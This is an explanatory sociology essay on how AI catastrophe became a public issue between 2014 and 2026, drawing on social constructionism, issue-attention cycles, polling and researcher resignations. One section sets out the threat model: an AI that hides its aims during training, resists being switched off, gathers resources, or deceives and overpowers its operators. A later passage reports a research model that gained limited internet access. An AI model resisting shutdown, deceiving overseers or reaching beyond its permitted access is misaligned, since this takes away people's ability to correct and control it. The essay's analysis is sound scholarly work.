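# How AI Catastrophe Became a Public Issue: Claims-Making and the Sociology of Social Problems

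## What does it mean to say that a social problem is constructed?

The sociology of social problems is the study of how matters such as poverty, drug use or pollution become public issues. For much of the twentieth century, sociologists took the problems as given and looked for their causes and cures. Since the 1970s, many have asked instead who persuaded everyone else that something was wrong, and how. In this approach, called social constructionism, people "construct" a social problem when they get others to see a condition as harmful and as something that ought to be fixed. The approach suits any issue with a campaign behind it, including AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control as a result of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2014 this prospect mostly worried a small circle of philosophers and computer scientists, but by 2026 governments were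 arguing about it in public.

### Two definitions of a social problem

In the older view, a social problem is a harmful condition, and sociologists are the people qualified to identify it. Schneider recounts in *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems* that early American textbooks called such conditions "pathologies", a word they used for whatever offended the values their writers assumed all Americans shared. The sociologist C. Wright Mills reviewed these books in 1943 and found that they reflected the outlook of a conservative, Protestant middle class that distrusted cities. Mid-century theorists such as Robert Merton preferred the terms "disorganization" and "dysfunction", meaning that a society is not working properly and prevents some people from succeeding by the rules they were taught. These terms sounded more scientific, but theorists still had to decide what a properly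 working society looks like, and according to Schneider nobody defined dysfunction precisely enough for researchers to identify it reliably.

Schneider's main objection is that something is a problem only by some standard, and if that standard is the sociologist's own, a list of social problems is just a list of things sociologists disapprove of. A plainer difficulty is that public concern doesn't always match the harm. People have lived in terrible conditions for generations while nobody with a public voice complained, and people have panicked over dangers that turned out to be small. Someone who studies only the conditions will have trouble explaining either case.

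The sociologist Herbert Blumer took up this difficulty in "Social Problems as Collective Behavior" (1971). He argued that people create social problems by collectively defining them as such, and that sociologists were wrong to look for these problems in objective conditions. The process has five steps: an issue emerges, it gains legitimacy, people mobilise around it, officials draw up a plan, and the plan changes as they carry it out. An issue can fail at any of these steps, however serious the harm.

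Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse turned this line of thought into a research programme with their book *Constructing Social Problems* (1977). They defined social problems as the activities of people or groups who assert grievances and make claims "with respect to some putative conditions". On this definition, the social problem of homelessness would consist of the lawsuits, press conferences, petitions, picket lines and letters of protest about homelessness, rather than homelessness itself. Sociologists call this activity claims-making and the people who engage in it claims-makers, whether or not their claims are true.

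A putative, or alleged, condition is the condition as claims-makers describe it, and the analyst leaves open whether the description is accurate. Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse’s ‘Radical’ Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, illustrates this restriction with Spector and Kitsuse's distinction between the sociology of organised crime and the sociology of the *social problem* of organised crime. Researchers in the first field study gangsters, while those in the second study the prosecutors, journalists and senators who talk about gangsters. The second group asks whether a claim is viable, meaning that people sustain it and act on it, and treats its validity as a separate question. One example in the 1977 book is the charge that Soviet psychiatrists were diagnosing political dissidents as mentally ill and confining them to hospitals. Spector and Kitsuse traced how American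 psychiatrists took up the charge and what evidence they cited, without ruling on whether it was correct.

None of this was wholly new. Spector told Caniglia and Recchi (2018), in *What use is social problems theory*, that writers since the 1920s had been repeating that social problems are what people think they are. Those writers then went back to studying the conditions anyway. Spector and Kitsuse ruled this out by treating claims as both necessary and sufficient for a social problem to exist.

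They also proposed a provisional "natural history" in four stages, which Miller (2018) summarises in *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems*. In stage one, claims-makers persuade others that their concern is justified. In stage two, they win acceptance for a response, and an official body takes up the matter. In stage three, people complain about the response itself, for instance that the agency is slow or that the law doesn't address the problem. In stage four, the dissatisfied set up their own institutions as alternatives or rivals to the official ones. Spector told Caniglia and Recchi that people may first complain that nothing is being done about something, and later that what is being done is wrong. He added that he and his co-author never meant that every problem goes through the same sequence.

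Miller still has "serious concerns" about the natural history. Researchers who use it tend to pick campaigns that ended in laws and agencies, and so decide in advance which problems count as real. This is a fair worry about studies of AI catastrophe too. Anyone who starts from the attention the issue gets in 2026 and works backwards is likely to see a steady rise and forget the many warnings about other technologies that led to nothing.

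### Moral entrepreneurs

Spector and Kitsuse took much of their approach from the sociology of deviance, especially from Howard Becker. In *Outsiders* (1963), a book about marijuana smokers and jazz musicians, among others, Becker argued that "social groups create deviance by making rules whose infraction constitutes deviance". He called the people who make these rules moral entrepreneurs.

*Moral Entrepreneurship Revisited* (2015), a study of Rotterdam police officers who monitor the city's cannabis shops, divides moral entrepreneurs into rule creators, of whom the crusading reformer is the model, and rule enforcers, such as the police. Teaching notes on Becker's chapter, djjr-courses' *Becker*, give as examples of crusaders the American prohibitionists and Anthony Comstock, who campaigned against obscenity in the nineteenth century. Such crusaders typically believe they are helping people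 worse off than themselves. Enforcers are less naive and more pragmatic. Becker noticed that the need to keep their jobs pushes them to claim both that their efforts are succeeding and that the problem is as bad as ever.

The term "moral entrepreneur" sounds contemptuous to many people, but using it doesn't imply a judgment of the cause. It applies to the campaigners who abolished slavery as well as to the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock. It also applies to people on more than one side of an argument about AI, since someone who campaigns against a proposed restriction may be as much a crusader as the person who proposed it.

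### Taking a claim apart: missing children

In his 1987 article "Rhetoric in Claims-Making", the American sociologist Joel Best divided claims into three parts, using terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how arguments work. *Grounds* are statements about the facts, such as what the problem is, whom it affects and how large it is. *Warrants* are the values that justify moving from those facts to a demand. *Conclusions* are the demands. In a claim about a factory, for example, the ground might be that it is leaking mercury into a river, the warrant that nobody should have to drink poison, and the conclusion that the factory must close. The division is useful because people who disagree often disagree about only one part. The factory's owner is unlikely to dispute the warrant, but will say that the amounts are tiny or that a filter would be enough.

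Best's own case was the American campaign about missing children. Government officials and parents launched it in the early 1980s, according to the abstract of his *Threatened Children* (1990).

The grounds began with a definition. *Best Rhetoric in Claimsmaking*, djjr-courses' outline of the 1987 article for students, dates the phrase "missing children" to about 1981 and lists the three kinds of case it combined: runaways, children taken by a parent without custody, and children abducted by strangers. Organisations for parents in custody disputes already existed, but reporters and officials had paid them little attention. They had much more success once they linked their cause to abduction by strangers.

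Advocates for missing children used examples such as Etan Patz, who vanished in 1979, and Adam Walsh, a six-year-old who was abducted and murdered in 1981. Very few cases resembled these. But as the American magazine Reason points out, advocates who included runaways in their estimates could say that hundreds of thousands of children went missing every year. This broad definition let people associate the most horrifying and rare cases with a total that came mostly from the most common ones.

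The estimates were the weakest part of the grounds. Campaign groups spoke of as many as 1.5 million disappearances a year, 50,000 kidnappings by strangers and 4,000 murders. In May 1985 an investigation by the Denver Post (1985) found these numbers greatly exaggerated, and in September the Los Angeles Times compared them with official records in *Hysteria Inflates Estimates of Missing Children* (1985). The FBI had 67 cases of children kidnapped by strangers in 1984, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had firm records of 142. About 95 percent of missing-children reports concerned runaways, most of whom came home within three days. All homicides of American children under 15 totaled about 900 a year, compared with the 4,000 murders the groups claimed.

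Some of the inflation came from counting new reports without subtracting closed cases. In March 1985 the FBI's computer received 27,489 new reports of missing juveniles, while 27,520 cases, some from earlier months, came off the list. Certain groups multiplied a single month's new reports by twelve and arrived at more than 300,000 missing children. An FBI spokesman offered a cruder test. He said that more than 50,000 American soldiers had died in Vietnam and almost everyone knew one of them, then asked how many people knew an abducted child. Child Find, the oldest of the organisations, had strongly supported the figure of 50,000, but by September 1985 it put the number below 600. Best (1989), in *Dark Figures and Child Victims*, later compared several official sources and reached a similar result, with perhaps 200 to 600 cases a year of the most serious kind, in which the child was murdered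 or stayed missing for a long time.

Almost nobody disputed the warrants, such as the claim that children are precious and blameless. Claims-makers also linked abduction to other evils, as Senator Paul Simon did in a letter to colleagues that mentioned prostitution and child pornography, and argued that existing policy was failing. Critics of the numbers could easily seem not to care about children, so the Los Angeles Times made sure to say that one missing child is too many.

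Best divides the conclusions into three types: greater awareness, prevention, and new measures of social control. Dairies printed missing children's photographs on milk cartons, parents had their children fingerprinted, and legislators gave the police new duties. *Claims making in the case study of missing children* (Griggs, 1990) reports that one of these duties was to obtain a missing child's dental records within 48 hours.

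In 1988 Griggs wrote a study for a California police college on how missing children would affect law enforcement over the next decade. After reading Best's article, Griggs concluded that the study had taken the problem's existence for granted and had perhaps "unwittingly contributed to constructing a social problem of questionable character". Griggs then wrote a master's thesis criticising the study. The thesis still repeats the figure of 1.5 million, though it warns that nobody knows the exact count, and it also gives an estimate that parents abduct between 25,000 and 500,000 children a year. Two newspapers had discredited the statistics five years earlier. Griggs also observed that public concern had continued unabated through 1988, so the claim was almost as viable as before even though its validity had been badly damaged.

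### What people who warn of AI catastrophe claim

The same analysis applies to the claim about AI. Its grounds start from *superintelligence*, an AI system far better than the most capable people at nearly every kind of mental work, including science, persuasion and the design of further AI. Those who issue the warnings think companies may well succeed in building such a system.

They then point to the difficulty of *alignment*, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. They adjust an enormous number of internal settings until its behaviour scores well on chosen tasks, and infer from the results how it will behave elsewhere. A system could score well throughout training and still pursue something else when circumstances change. The claims-makers add that nearly any aim would give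 a capable system a reason to stop people from switching it off, and to acquire money, computing power and influence, because these would help it achieve that aim.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that affect them. It might happen suddenly, if a system deceived or overpowered its operators, or slowly, if people handed over one decision after another until they had no practical way to take them back. It becomes an AI catastrophe if it is permanent, or if the systems' activities destroy what humans need to stay alive.

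A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. Some critics doubt that superintelligence is possible any time soon; others expect it but think alignment will be manageable, or that a badly aligned system would fail to achieve its goals. The warrants are easier to accept, since almost everyone cares about human survival. The conclusions range from more money for safety research to an international ban on building superintelligence.

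Unlike claims about missing children, claims about AI catastrophe cannot be confirmed or deflated by counting cases. In 1985 a reporter could telephone the FBI and ask how many kidnappings it had on file, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet. The grounds for these claims are arguments, forecasts and experiments on existing systems that may or may not resemble future ones. Most people's views on the issue therefore depend heavily on whom they find credible.

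### Constructed does not mean false

To call AI catastrophe a constructed problem is to describe how people give it meaning, which leaves open whether the danger is real. Constructionists set the condition itself aside as a rule of method, though the field has long disputed whether they can really keep it aside. People have long misread this rule as a denial that the condition exists. Loseke and Best (2015), in *Constructionist Futures*, describe a 2013 conference at which speakers made this mistake and attacked constructionists for denying that harmful conditions are real. A constructed problem can still involve real harm. Even the missing-children campaign, which used absurd numbers, concerned some real kidnappings and murders.

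Lead poisoning shows that a serious harm can continue for decades while few people make claims about it. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Two years later Alice Hamilton, a physician and expert on industrial poisons, warned officials about it, but the companies kept selling it, and the United States government did not start to phase it out until the 1970s. Lead damaged children's brains throughout that half-century. For most of that time, leaded petrol was barely a social problem on Spector and Kitsuse's definition, until researchers, doctors and campaigners made it one.

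Ozone depletion also needed claims-makers to become a public issue. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere and let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. They took the warning to journalists and legislators. Manufacturers replied that it was an unproven theory, which in a sense it was, because nobody had yet measured the loss. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production of the gases two years later.

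## How did AI catastrophe become a public issue between 2014 and 2026?

Public interest in AI catastrophe rose briefly in 2014, climbed much higher in 2023, fell back through 2024 and early 2025, and surged again in September 2026. Two models from the study of social problems help explain why interest in an issue might rise and fall like this. In one, a single issue passes through a life cycle, and in the other, all issues compete for limited attention.

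### Two models of public attention

The life cycle is the five-stage "issue-attention cycle", which the American economist Anthony Downs set out in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public pays little attention. In the second stage, "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", dramatic events alert the public, and politicians assure them that the country can soon solve the problem. In the third, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that the problem often comes from something millions of them like, as smog comes from cars. In the fourth, interest declines because people get discouraged, avoid thinking about the problem or get bored, and by then a newer issue is usually in its second stage. The fifth, post-problem stage is a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

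An issue in the fifth stage still has an advantage over one in the first, because the agencies and programmes that governments create during the alarm tend to outlive it. Downs's example is the Office of Economic Opportunity, which continued after Americans had lost interest in the War on Poverty.

Downs relied on his own impressions rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of his idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, during or just after the peak of public concern. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity was on average 66 percent greater after the peak than before it. The exact figure deserves little weight because the data on defence before its peak cover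 only the 1930s. But the result supports Downs's point that a government seldom completely drops a problem it has taken up.

Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) proposed the second model, in which problems compete for scarce public attention in "public arenas", such as legislatures, courts, newspapers, films, books, charitable foundations and professional societies. Each arena has a carrying capacity. A newspaper has only so many columns and a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, so most problems never enter them. Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the resulting hierarchy: a few problems have "celebrity status", professionals and activists sustain a larger number, and most stay on the margins.

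Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* lists five things that help a problem win a place in a public arena: drama, novelty, the support of powerful interests, a good fit with the arena's routines, and a connection to existing cultural worries. AI catastrophe has drama and cultural familiarity, since extinction is about as dramatic as a claim can be and films had shown murderous machines for decades. Novelty is harder, because audiences stop listening to a warning they have heard several times. Forecasts also fit poorly with the routines of journalism, because editors want something that happened today and a forecast isn't tied to a particular day. Much of the coverage has therefore been about people doing something, such as resigning, testifying or signing a letter.

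Maratea studied the blogs of the mid-2000s, which gave claims-makers almost unlimited space, although readers had no more time than before. Almost 90 percent of blogs got fewer than 100 visits a day, and the few that influenced events did so because mainstream journalists and politicians read them. For years, people who feared AI catastrophe could likewise publish as much as they wanted online, but very few outsiders noticed.

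### From the first warnings to ChatGPT

The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe was old by 2014. The mathematician I. J. Good had described in 1965 how a machine that could design better machines might leave human intelligence far behind, and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about such machines since the early 2000s. In 2014 more famous people took up the claim. In May the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists asked in a British newspaper whether anyone was taking the risk seriously enough. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it to his followers, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

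Reporters wrote these stories because of who was speaking, not in response to an accident or breakthrough. Although the interest soon faded, it led donors to fund safety research and small institutes to hire staff. In 2015, partly out of the same worry, Musk and others founded OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. In Hilgartner and Bosk's hierarchy, the problem had moved from the margins to the middle level, where specialists sustain attention to an issue.

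Governments mostly left the issue of AI catastrophe to specialists. A White House report in October 2016 concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Britain's 2021 national AI strategy mentioned only in passing that the government took the risk seriously.

### The peak of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Anyone with a browser could now talk to the kind of system the warnings were about. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful models. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, left Google to speak freely about its dangers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to regulate the industry. At the end of the month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement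 comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The claim spread from one arena to another much as Hilgartner and Bosk describe. News reports led to hearings, the hearings led to more news reports, and by autumn heads of government were involved. In October President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In November Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test new models.

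Politicians also showed some of the confidence that Downs describes. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted the country to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and many American politicians talked as if a law would pass within months. More than 60 senators attended the private forums that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, held on AI. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the forums led to a policy framework but no law, and none of the more than 150 AI bills in one recent Congress passed.

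### Retreat and revival

In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and face lawsuits if they caused catastrophic harm through negligence. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did investors and several Democratic members of Congress, who said it would drive companies out of the state and hurt smaller developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, saying that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

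Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A month later, the summit series that had started at Bletchley Park moved to Paris, where the hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

This resembles Downs's third and fourth stages, but the retreat was far from universal. The European Union's AI Act, which places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, came into force in August 2024, the month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from regulating AI. That vote is weak evidence of concern about extinction, since many senators were thinking about children, consumers or states' rights. But in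 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder successor to SB 1047 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. That same month, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in October another open letter called for a ban on superintelligence.

### September 2026 and after

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, resigned and published a post accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios among the outlets that covered the warnings. By 11 September the news agency AFP was addressing whether AI could kill everyone for readers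 around the world, in an article that Digital Journal published as *Doomsday tech* (2026).

Politicians moved almost as quickly. The day after that article, The News International reported that the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were jointly sponsoring a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block any model that posed a catastrophic risk. Cruz had been the leading supporter of the plan that lost 99 to 1. The bill's examples of catastrophe were biological weapons and nuclear threats, which are easier for a legislator to picture than machines escaping human control.

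OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working on their own joint oversight body, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, according to Yaktu's *Les géants de l’IA veulent créer leur propre organe de supervision* (2026).

OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes this to a technical problem, a research model that had gained limited access to the internet, rather than to the public alarm. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, before the surge began.

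Diplomats also took up the issue, but they agreed on little that was binding. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which sets no deadlines. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further and called for a global framework with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

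The available figures don't show how large the surge was compared with 2023. Yaktu counted 150 sources at 66 outlets for the oversight story alone, which is a lot for one day's news, but a count for one story provides no baseline. Views on X are also uncertain evidence of attention, because a view doesn't mean that someone read the post. A proper comparison would need a long series drawn from the same outlets, like the twenty-five years of biotechnology coverage that Nisbet (2006) analysed. For AI catastrophe, it would also need search terms that still worked after people had renamed the problem several times. The volume of coverage is also a poor measure of its quality. Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that all the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

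### What the polls asked

Pollsters took up the issue within two days. In its daily question for 10 September 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI "ending all human life" was a realistic or unrealistic prospect. American pollsters soon followed, most with their own questions.

A Politico poll published on 16 September asked Americans how large the risk was that AI would one day destroy humanity. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket* (2026), 17 percent called it almost certain, 20 percent seriously high and about a third moderate. About 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters rated the risk as moderate or worse, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. Landymore (2026) reported the poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The headline is wrong because someone who calls a risk moderate is probably not terrified, and one poll can't show the change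 in opinion that "now" implies.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of American adults worried that the AI of the future "could potentially threaten human survival". This total combines the 38 percent who were very concerned with the 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. The wording is easy to agree with because "could potentially" covers even a remote chance.

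In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, SmarterArticles reports. So a majority already accepted the claim eleven months before the surge. The gap between this 53 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent doesn't show a rise of twenty points, because the polls asked different questions. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, YouGov that it isn't likely, and Politico that the risk is moderate.

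Polls can show a trend only if they put the same question to the same kind of sample at different times, as in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026). In 2023, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent. The two groups had been about equally worried in 2023 and were now 17 points apart. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar division on a broader question. In that poll, which YouGov conducted with the Economist on 18–21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

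The YouGov comparison covers three years, so it can't isolate what happened in September. A Quinnipiac question asked in March 2026 and again in September comes closer. It asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. The question was about daily life, not human survival, so fear of extinction may well have grown while these answers stayed about the same. Still, the most talked-about month in the issue's history seems to have had little effect on what Americans expected AI to do to them personally.

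Poll answers on AI policy depend heavily on the options offered. Politico found that 48 percent favoured suspending AI development on the grounds that AI was already good enough. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In October AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, titled its report *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Most people seem to want AI companies to slow down, and a sizeable minority want them to stop, at least for a time.

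The public worries more about people misusing AI than about autonomous AI, the danger the best-known campaigners describe. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI doing the harm. Many of the 73 percent who said they feared for human survival may have had terrorists or governments in mind.

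Polls that measure concern about AI catastrophe also help make it a public issue. On the day Politico's results came out, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combined a polling figure with Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" on AI. A warning leads to a poll, the result becomes a headline, and a politician has a new reason to speak. Pollsters also tend to ask about a subject when it is in the news, so there are many results from periods of heavy coverage and few from the periods in between.

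### Did worry become a voting priority?

The survey questions above didn't make respondents choose between AI and other things they cared about. A respondent could be very concerned about extinction but more concerned about rent, and vote based on rent. Gallup has long asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, which is a harder test because respondents have to think of AI without being prompted.

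The midterm elections of November 2026 took place less than two months after Coxon resigned. The Democrats won, and concern about AI is higher among Democrats, but this is very little evidence that AI affected the result. The president's party usually loses seats at midterms, and the same pattern would appear if concerned Democrats had been going to vote Democratic anyway. When people discussed AI after the election, they often treated it as a local and economic issue. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were asking whether the result would slow the construction of data centres. Many people object to data centres because they use electricity and land, which requires no view about superintelligence.

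People's behaviour is further evidence of this. SmarterArticles notes that 85 percent of the chatbot users in the Yahoo survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, and imagines a reader who sees the warning and opens a chatbot within the hour. Such a reader isn't necessarily a hypocrite, since one person's boycott would do nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe. Still, this behaviour is what we would expect in Downs's third stage, with millions of people attached to a technology that alarms them. In AP-NORC's October survey, 21 percent of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

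Worry about AI catastrophe therefore seems to have become widespread without deciding many votes, but it may still have influenced politicians. Cruz and Thune could tell before any election that supporting safety tests was popular, since 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

### One cycle, several waves or a staircase?

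The whole story can be fitted into one Downs cycle, although the middle fits well and the end is less convincing. On this reading, the years up to 2022 are the pre-problem stage, 2023 is the alarmed discovery, SB 1047 and Paris are the realisation of cost and the decline, and September 2026 is one of the revivals that Downs expected in the fifth stage. The end is less convincing because the "revival" brought in powerful opponents of regulation who had held out through the supposed peak.

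The beginning of Downs's cycle also fits this case poorly. Downs thought that conditions were usually worse before the public noticed them than afterwards, as with poverty and malnutrition in the United States. But AI systems became far more capable between 2014 and 2026, so the same rise in concern might have come from a public responding sensibly to the change. AI catastrophe also differs from the problems Downs had in mind, which hurt a minority while most people are comfortable. Nobody has died from an AI catastrophe so far, but if the warnings are right, everyone is at risk.

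Public attention came in several waves, triggered by warnings from famous people in 2014, ChatGPT in 2023, and a public resignation in 2026. It also rose and fell at different times in different arenas, as Hilgartner and Bosk would expect. In August 2024, the EU's AI Act came into force while California's companies were fighting SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. In 2025, the White House lost interest while attention was recovering in bookshops and state legislatures.

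Laws and institutions seem to have built up from one wave to the next, though unevenly. The first wave left research groups and donors. The second left government institutes and contributed to European and Californian law, and all of these were in place before September 2026. There were also setbacks. In Peters and Hogwood's terms, Trump's repeal of Biden's order was a "termination", while the British and American safety institutes went through "succession" in 2025, when their governments kept them running under new names that put less emphasis on safety. It is harder to say whether the low points of public concern also rose, because pollsters asked so little in the quiet years. The 53 percent in October 2025 suggests that worry did not vanish between the peaks, but the revival had already begun by then.

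This staircase pattern also depends partly on where the story stops, as Miller's criticism of natural histories would suggest. Someone writing in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, could have described a typical case of Downs's issue-attention cycle that was nearly over.

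## Who made the claims, and why were they believed?

Few people can check the arguments about AI catastrophe for themselves, so whether people believe them depends a lot on who makes them. In 2014 the best-known warnings came from famous people outside the field. In 2023 two of the researchers who founded modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said they had changed their minds about its dangers. In 2026 the most widely read warning of all came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old employee almost nobody had heard of. People had different reasons for believing each of them, some better than others.

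### Prestigious outsiders

Stephen Hawking was a cosmologist, Elon Musk ran car and rocket companies, and Bill Gates had co-founded Microsoft. Gates joined the other two in voicing concern in January 2015, when he told Reddit users that he didn't understand "why some people are not concerned" about superintelligence. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls such people "expanding experts", whose expertise in other fields is undeniable but whose knowledge of AI is questionable. Galanos followed their statements in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. AI experts were largely absent from these debates.

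AI experts were also arguing about the matter in public, though Hawking was more newsworthy. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, was one of the three scientists who signed the newspaper article with Hawking in May 2014. Two years later the AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled colleagues and concluded that experts didn't see superintelligence as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not addressed the argument of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

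The influence on policy was also modest, at least in the United States, where the 2016 White House report mentioned the long-term worry mainly to set it aside.

Galanos's criticism applies equally to famous people who dismissed the danger. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Neither was an AI researcher. Hawking's lack of expertise doesn't make the claim false, since he was repeating arguments that Russell and others could defend in detail, but anyone who believed it only because Hawking made it had a poor reason.

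### Founders who changed their minds

Hinton knew AI well, having spent decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. But his authority to speak for AI as a whole is fairly recent. Galanos writes in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* that neural-network researchers used to avoid the name "artificial intelligence" because it belonged to a rival school that programmed computers with explicit rules and logic. By 2023 neural networks were so successful that most people meant them when they said "AI", and Hinton had adopted the name.

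When Hinton left Google that May, he told the New York Times that he no longer believed general AI was decades away. He had also assumed that neural networks would improve as they became more like brains. He now suspected that digital systems might already learn in a better way than brains do, partly because thousands of copies of one system can share whatever any of them learns.

Bengio had likewise thought that machines as capable as people were decades or even centuries away. After trying ChatGPT, he decided they might arrive within a few years. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and turned his research towards safety. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to continue that work.

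Changes of mind like Hinton's and Bengio's tend to persuade people more than warnings from someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been saying the same thing for twenty years. Both men had good reason to keep thinking well of their own work, so it is natural to suppose that strong evidence moved them. Most of that evidence was public, though, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with them, looked at the same systems and remained unconvinced. Anyone who wants to defer to the founders of the field therefore has to choose among them. Press coverage gives little help, because reporters are more likely to write about a scientist who changes their mind than one who doesn't.

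### The departures of 2024

The people who left OpenAI in 2024 complained more about the company than about AI in general. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team for controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His co-leader Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left the same week.

Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI a month earlier. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely about the industry. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth.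 After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped the threat and he kept his shares.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His warning got about a million views in two days.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and both were "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what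 was at stake for civilisation. He said that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they thought any rival would be less careful.

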